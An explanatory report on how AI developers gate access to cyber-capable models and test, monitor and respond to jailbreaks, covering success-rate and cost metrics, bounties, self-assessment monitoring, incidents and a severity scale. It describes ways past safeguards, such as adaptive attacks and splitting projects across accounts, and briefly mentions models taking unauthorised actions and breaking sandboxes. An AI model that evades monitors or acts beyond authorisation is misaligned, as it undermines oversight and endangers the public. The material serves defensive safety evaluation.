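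Some organisations can do nothing to improve their chances of getting access, even when the developer's concerns are sensible. A hospital's security team, for example, has no control over its country's laws. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the legal environment an applicant works in, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

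The choice of members is contentious because access is commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators were rushing to get access. CrowdStrike had been a Glasswing member since April, while competitors outside the programme had to wait. Axios also noted that selective access lets the two AI companies keep hacking tools away from criminals while making money from them. Neither company is a neutral judge of who deserves access, because the applicants are its customers and sometimes its rivals.

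Anthropic's October rules partly address the complaint. An individual on a plan costing about $20 a month can now apply for Defense Access and expect a decision in two days, which is closer to OpenAI's original approach than to Glasswing's. Early members still start with an advantage in the most sensitive tier, because Anthropic is moving Glasswing organisations into it without a new review for current models.

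### How wide should access be?

Defenders' best argument for wider access is the number of flaws the first users found. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), some organisations in its limited programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. If a few hundred organisations found this many flaws, those outside the programme presumably have many similar ones they don't know about.

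Defenders may also have limited time to find vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. There is little reason to delay defenders' access if attackers will soon have an equivalent tool.

A count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of safety, though, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite its discoveries. Experts quoted by Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* consider repairs the bottleneck. More access would therefore help most where there are people to do the repairs. Volunteer software projects and water utilities often lack such people, so Anthropic now offers free scans to volunteer projects and sends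 engineers to some operators of critical infrastructure.

The case for narrow access is that the skills that help defenders also help attackers, and every new member adds to the risk of theft or abuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said in early June that no developer, to its knowledge, had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. The two statements can be reconciled because Fable's filters blocked nearly all advanced security work, whether defensive or malicious. Anthropic had found a way to protect the public version without solving the harder problem of telling defenders from attackers, and many defenders still needed Mythos.

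Developers can also give people the model's findings without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests patches. The customer gets a list of problems and proposed repairs, but can't directly ask the model to write an attack. A company that mainly wants its own software fixed gets much of the benefit of direct access, with far less for a thief to steal. A list of unpatched flaws would still be valuable to a thief, though, and the product doesn't help testers who need to demonstrate an attack.

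## How are safeguards tested, and how well do they hold?

Most users get a model with full safeguards, and developers, governments and nonprofits test those safeguards by attacking them. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. Testers mostly report how often attacks succeed, how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, how much money it takes to find one, or how capable the model remains after a jailbreak.

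### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rate is the easiest of these to measure. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures it for every major release. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The figures for three models from November 2026 are as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
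| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests with cash prizes. In the contest it ran from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants had any success, but they averaged 133 successes each. People who find an attack that works probably reuse it many times.

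An average success rate can't show whether one attack works reliably. Suppose a tester tries 54 attacks on a model and reports an average success rate of 1.4%. Every attack might work about once in 70 tries, which would be a nuisance for someone who needs dozens of answers. Or 53 of the attacks might never work while the other works three-quarters of the time, which would give the attacker a universal jailbreak.

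The rate also depends on which attacks the tester chose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, without its filters, refused 97.3% of a set of jailbreak attempts about high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%. This comparison makes Sol look weaker than it is, because OpenAI had automated attackers write prompts that would get past its models, and the test therefore consists largely of attacks suited to the older ones. Astra's score shows that it resists those attacks, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would handle attacks designed for it.

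OpenAI also uses a harder test, in which the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to the real problem, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Some tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave Astra a set of biology requests that it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but answered only 95.3% of the second, down from 99%. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused. OpenAI's policy may allow some of these, since the two organisations may classify requests differently.

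### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found one in every system it tested. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

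Safeguards now take longer to break. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the second's, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

This is progress, but the two times measure different activities. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, and the 7 hours inventing a new one. If the first developer had blocked the public attack, breaking the first model might also have taken hours. Each figure also comes from one search by one team, so luck could have made a large difference.

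*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes this work from inside the institute and calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that the experts keep getting better. Davies says the red team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. A model that took seven hours to jailbreak in 2026 would therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025. Attack time also measures only how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Once someone has found one, they can reuse it in seconds or give it to people who could never have found it themselves.

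Testers were still finding jailbreaks within hours in 2026. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Claude Fable 5, the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. In May 2025, OpenAI also gave the institute a continuing role, outside model launches, in attacking the company's biology safeguards.

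Results vary widely around the averages. One model Davies describes took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for different companies' latest models ranged from around 30 minutes to around 5 hours.

A model's capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how often attacks from a public contest beat them, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the rest mostly to how much effort developers put into defences. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because companies differ in many ways. The gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes is better evidence, because both tests used the same model and its developer had tried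 harder to protect one subject than the other.

### How much money it takes

Expert time is hard to compare between teams. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tried to estimate what jailbreaking costs by attacking several companies' models in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. In July 2026 the team used it to combine techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then assembled 500 more from techniques that tend to work.

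They tested each attack in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds. In the first, an attack had to get harmful answers to at least four of eight requests in a domain. In the second, it had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. They then tested the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests for the domain, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

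| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be an artifact of the test method. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain, while the same 500 attacks produced no universal jailbreaks against Claude or GPT. Anyone the stronger models refuse can try the weaker ones. Even the weaker models did better in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3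 but none against Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains. This fits UK AISI's view that safeguards become robust in the areas developers work on.

The dollar figures vary with the assumptions behind them and are much less reliable than the ranking of the models, which stayed the same under every set of assumptions tried. The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, many of which were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for a careful attacker who screens attacks cheaply and stops after confirming one. For Grok, this was $102 to $206 depending on the domain, excluding biology. For Gemini, it was $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the screening could pay more than $6,000 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini.

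These prices cover only what developers charge for using their models. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they exclude wages and the risk of getting caught. For someone starting from scratch, $58 is far too low an estimate. But even $14,000 wouldn't deter a serious group, so the price matters most for keeping out casual attackers.

Timm and colleagues also used automated graders to decide which answers were harmful. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed all three graders, which scored how fully it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of those the red team considered jailbroken.

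Those misses make the 75% cut-off harder for an attack to reach than it looks. In biology, the graders missed 20 of 60 jailbroken answers. At that rate, even an attack that got a harmful answer to every biology request would score only about 67% on average, too low to count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten passed in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the clean biology results for Grok and Gemini are weaker evidence than they seem. The graders also didn't check whether answers were correct.

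FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed industry minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose a standard that developers can meet with publicly described defences that their competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a pass "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Failing is more informative, because it means a model is open to attacks that other companies have learned to stop.

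### How capable a jailbroken model is

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it also makes the model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some attacks cut a model's usefulness by up to 91%, and that larger models lost at least as much as smaller ones. If that were still true, a developer could count this loss as an extra safeguard.

The best models no longer seem to lose much capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty. For each jailbreak and test, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

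When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, scored an average of 33.1% below its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, scored 7.7% below. On four of the five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did about as well as an ordinary Opus 4.5, so the typical jailbreak reduced the capability available to an attacker by roughly one model release. The strongest jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

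This undercuts an argument that Anthropic had recently used. In February 2026, when it judged the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons to be very low, Anthropic cited limited testing in which most jailbreaks seemed to make its models less capable, sometimes much less. Three months later, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommended that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks causing any meaningful loss of capability.

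Their tests may understate the loss on real projects, though. Multiple-choice questions are short, and the models lost more on those that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. A months-long weapons project resembles that task more than it resembles an exam. But one preliminary result is weak evidence for a safety case, and the trend across models suggests that the loss will shrink.

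### Bounties and automated attackers

Developers also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic runs its biology bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes for software firms. Approved participants sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a model with its filters on. They try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated grader scores the answers. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It also pays smaller amounts for partial ones, so that people don't give up after getting two or three answers. Between May 2025 and February 2026, an average of more than 100 people took part each month.

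A bounty gives some indication of how hard a system is to break. If a universal jailbreak for Claude cost $58 to find, many people would claim the $45,000 bounty for one. But Anthropic says that fairly extensive red-teaming found only a limited number. It also knew of no universal jailbreak for its filters that had become public in that period.

But a bounty attracts people who are willing to sign a contract and hand over what they find. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak, or who can sell it for more elsewhere, has no reason to take part. The participants also all work on the same eight questions, so a developer that trains its filters on their attempts could protect those questions better than the rest of the subject.

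Deciding what deserves a reward is harder for cyberattacks. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but pointed out that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Simply counting jailbreaks would give the Amazon researchers' technique, which by Anthropic's account reached only routine defensive work, the same weight as a jailbreak that produced a working attack on a power grid.

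AI systems can now do much of this searching. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports an October 2026 comparison between an automated red-teaming system and the bounties the company ran from April to September. Both tested three generations of Anthropic's biology filters with the same eight questions, giving 24 combinations of question and filter. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

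The bounties had therefore left a lot undiscovered, despite large prizes. Expert hours are also less reassuring, because an attacker with a good automated system may need very few of them. Anthropic hasn't yet published the details, including how much computing power the system used or whether it had inside information. The result doesn't show that a criminal could quickly do the same, and an outsider would also have to send many suspicious requests without losing the account.

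In OpenAI's search on Astra, the automated attackers could often read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which made weaknesses easier to find. In one part of the effort, the model under attack alone used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 specialised AI chips for more than eight days. None of the old jailbreaks that OpenAI retried worked noticeably better than before, but the search found new ones that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place for these and kept testing.

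Meanwhile, four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra for OpenAI. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which take into account how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much ability the model keeps. If OpenAI had published only the firms' results, Astra's safeguards would have looked stronger than they were.

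### What a clean result proves

Statistics gives a simple answer to how much one can learn from a series of failed attacks. Suppose that a share p of all the attacks of some kind would work. If a tester picks n of them independently and at random, the chance that every one fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A large p would make a clean result very unlikely, so the tester can rule out large values. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

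p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 100 attacks fail in a row can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of such attacks work. After 1,000 failures in a row, the limit is 0.3%. To get it down to one in a million, the tester would need three million failures in a row.

FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore leave an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts in all, but that doesn't lower the limit, which depends on how many random attacks they tried. Their toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 were a fair sample of those, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still be among the rest.

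FAR.AI used the same rule to get its lower limit of about $14,000. If no more than 0.3% of the attacks work, someone picking at random would have to pay for at least 333 tests on average, though a lucky attacker could succeed on the first. Random search found no working attacks on Claude or GPT, or on Grok and Gemini in biology, so the limit is the same for all of them. It reflects how long FAR.AI searched and can't show which of these systems is stronger.

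The rule doesn't apply to the 500 expert-guided attacks, because the red-teamer chose them deliberately. They are still probably better evidence. Most worked on Grok and nearly half worked on Gemini, so they were clearly good attacks, but none became universal against Claude or GPT.

Even a very low limit applies only to attacks like those tested. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which keep adjusting to how a particular model responds, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models. *A red-team study* of two Anthropic models found the same pattern.

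*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Both models stopped nearly all attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. Adaptive attacks have beaten strong filters elsewhere too. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated one that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

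This explains how the same models can look unbreakable in one test and breakable in another. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. UK AISI's experts found them for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 within hours, and reportedly for GPT-5.6 as well. The developers may have fixed some of those flaws before FAR.AI began, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. But FAR.AI's result mainly shows that low-effort, ready-made attacks no longer work on these models, not that skilled people with a few days would fail.

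A test result that shows no weaknesses can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, which suggests that developers keep adjusting the safeguards. An update may fix a weakness or introduce one, and a customer can't tell which from last month's test.

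## What happens when someone gets past the safeguards?

Skilled testers still find jailbreaks for the best-protected models, so developers have to assume that some attackers will too. The harm that follows depends partly on how quickly the developer notices and responds.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A live filter has to decide almost at once, using only the conversation so far. Offline monitoring, which checks conversations afterward, has neither limit. The developer can use a larger model with longer instructions, read a conversation to its end, and compare it with everything else the same account has done. Human reviewers can look at the worst cases. A false alarm takes up some of their time but doesn't interrupt the user.

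Offline monitoring also gives attackers less to learn from. When a filter blocks a message, the attacker knows it failed and can reword it, but an attacker whose conversation is silently flagged learns nothing until the developer acts.

The drawback is that the user already has the answer. This matters more for a cyberattack, which may be over the same day, than for a weapons project that lasts months.

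Even so, by February 2026 Anthropic had given offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse less priority because it found the results hard to act on. This is probably partly because real attackers are rare, and because a single conversation about virology often doesn't show whether the user is a student or a threat.

### Self-assessment

By October, Anthropic had a cheaper way to monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude now rates its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the user asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether it refused the request. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

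This takes little extra computation because Claude has just read the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. It only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens, whereas a separate monitor would have to process the whole text again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

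Anthropic trained Claude to do this in two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. The training adjusted Claude only on the assessments, so that it wouldn't also learn from the harmful conversations they described. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded assessments that used the right format, identified the harm correctly and gave a priority close to the stronger model's.

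On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't reflect any harmful conversations that both systems miss.

More capable models are much better at catching violations. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested models of four sizes at the same false positive rate, and the share of violations they caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. The model still caught nearly as many cases of the missing type, including at least 80% of the fraud cases. It seems to draw on a general understanding of harm, which is useful when criminals invent something new.

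A 1% false positive rate would be terrible for a filter that blocks people, and it is still a lot for human reviewers. Take the invented service from earlier, with a million conversations a day, and suppose that 50,000 accounts have 20 conversations each. The system would wrongly flag about 10,000 conversations a day. But reviewers could choose to look only at accounts with at least three flags. If false flags fall at random, the chance that a harmless account gets three or more in a day is

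1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) − (190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.001

That leaves about 50 harmless accounts a day to check. An attacker who has five harmful conversations in a day, each with a 78% chance of being flagged, would reach three flags about 93% of the time.

Anthropic does something similar. Every night, its system groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. In practice, though, false flags aren't random. A penetration tester will trigger them all day, so an administrator can add a note to the model's instruction listing the software the tester may attack. The model then ignores work on that software and flags attacks on anything else. An attacker who asks one dangerous question a day would never reach three flags in a day.

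Self-assessment relies on the model that has just gone along with a jailbreak to recognise it as one. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) describes this weakness as a circular dependency. If the attacker convinced Claude that a request was innocent, Claude may report that it was innocent. Small separate monitors often misunderstand context, but a prompt that fools the main model doesn't necessarily fool them.

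When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block answers in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, since attackers could see what triggered a block and try again. That is a good reason to keep the check in the background, but it also means that attackers found many ways to get a harmful answer without being flagged. Self-assessment would be a poor replacement for separate monitors, but it is clearly a useful addition to them. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

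### What monitoring has caught

The biggest find was a business customer whose account had produced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led the company to a gang using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Other flags concerned attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train rival models, and cases where Claude had taken actions its user hadn't authorised.

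None of these cases involved biological weapons, where Anthropic had found the results of monitoring hard to act on. Running a scam or generating a stream of abuse material produces thousands of similar conversations with no innocent explanation. Someone trying to make a weapon might produce only a few dozen, most of which would look like ordinary scientific work.

Anthropic publishes its more notable investigations in threat reports. The September edition, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, biological misuse and conventional weapons. In one case, a group whose methods resembled those of Russian state hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. When security software detected one of the group's hacking tools, its AI agents rewrote the tool until it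 went undetected.

Anthropic stopped the operation, but only after the group had extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The group had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

A second set of cases involved criminals apparently linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They stole AI API keys from companies they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But in one of their break-ins, they went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A nightly review of flags would have been too late to help that victim, though it could have protected the next one.

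The biological cases are harder to judge. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The safeguards took effect before Claude gave any help. But scientists apply for research funding all the time, and we can't tell from this case whether the user meant any harm.

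Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in this period, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging, since Fable had the strongest filters and criminals had good reason to want the best model. But the findings would look the same if skilled attackers had used Fable without Anthropic noticing. Fable had also been out for less than three months by the end of August, and was unavailable for almost three weeks of that time.

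### What monitoring can miss

An attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on projects divided this way. Some monitors see only one message, while others see the whole conversation so far and have to judge what the assistant is helping to achieve. Reading the whole conversation helps, but not if the attacker sends each step from a different account or gives some steps to another company's model. To catch someone using several accounts, the developer would first have to link the accounts, for instance through payment details or the way they connect.

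Monitoring also requires data, and Anthropic keeps none for some business customers. It can still run automatic checks during their conversations, but investigators can't read them afterward. Anthropic keeps other customers' Fable conversations for 30 days, but a weapons project can last months, so that may be too short unless it keeps the flags for longer.

The largest known gap was Anthropic's mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Outside vendors had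 vetted the contractors, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even an amateur weapon-maker.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent and mark high-risk conversations, of which there were 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

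Anthropic was probably lucky. Keeping old transcripts proved useful, because the company could search conversations from 2025 with a 2026 model. But it took eleven months to notice that a safeguard was off, and a layered defence gives little protection when one setting disables two of the layers. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

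In a separate incident on the same platforms, detection took much longer than response. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models they weren't supposed to have. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biology filters. The contractors had had access for several weeks when Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, and Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

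### What developers do about it

Closing the account is the quickest response but often the weakest, because a banned user can open another account or steal one. In the ShinyHunters case, the API key belonged to a victim company, so cancelling it stopped the thief but could also have interrupted that company's work.

Developers can also retrain their filters on examples of the attack, which may block related attacks as well. This protects against everyone who knows the technique, including people the developer has never identified.

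If the attacker has moved to another service, the developer can still warn others. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate in the cases it published in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are also part of an information-sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, although outsiders don't know how much they use it.

A developer can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after the US government intervened.

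### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's cyber filter. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

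The US government learned of the Amazon report and, on Friday, June 12, applied export controls to both models. The controls took effect immediately and barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks going through the evidence with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days.

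The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic says that when the classifier misses an attempt, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. False positives were most disruptive for customers who called Fable through the API. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that these customers got an outright refusal unless they had set up a fallback to another model.

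Those extra blocks have become less common. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the November version of Fable blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the new version's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

### How serious was the bypass?

By cutting off foreign users overnight, the government implied that it considered the bypass serious. The order also covered Mythos, which had few cyber filters, so officials may have been worried about the model's abilities in general as well as the one technique. Anthropic's account doesn't give their reasons, but it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

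Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It tested less capable models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic believes the technique allowed only routine defensive work, which the filter blocks as a safety margin.

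This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. If weaker models can find the same flaws, those flaws were easy to find, and the researchers might have been able to find harder ones with the same method. To rule that out, someone would have to try the technique on targets that only Fable could crack. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only what the researchers obtained, and a more ambitious attacker might have obtained more.

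The demonstration code also does not quite match the description of routine defensive work. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of the cyber activities its filters are meant to block. The list classifies writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Fable was supposed to refuse even though security professionals do it every day. Finding flaws that other models can already find is only "low-risk dual use". So by Anthropic's own rules, the main part of the Amazon finding was minor, but the filter should have blocked the exploit.

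Outside specialists were more interested in the consequences than in the technique. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, calls Anthropic's June 30 post likely one of the year's more consequential on AI safety, mostly because of the dispute around it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call the bypass "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and add that even limited jailbreaks can be dangerous in high-risk subjects.

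The published evidence suggests Anthropic was right that this bypass did little to help attackers. By September, Anthropic was letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what the Amazon researchers had got the model to do. But in June, the government had to act just three days after the release of a new and very capable model, with no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one.

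### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by proposing a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software and decide which to fix first. The published version of Anthropic's scale is an early draft that covers only cyberattacks.

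The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four questions and adding up the scores.

The first is capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if its output could have severe consequences and either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up. If only a few of its many answers work, the score is lower because the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those few. A jailbreak that provides no gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of any other factor.

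Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A technique that is already public gets the top score, and one that took months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero.

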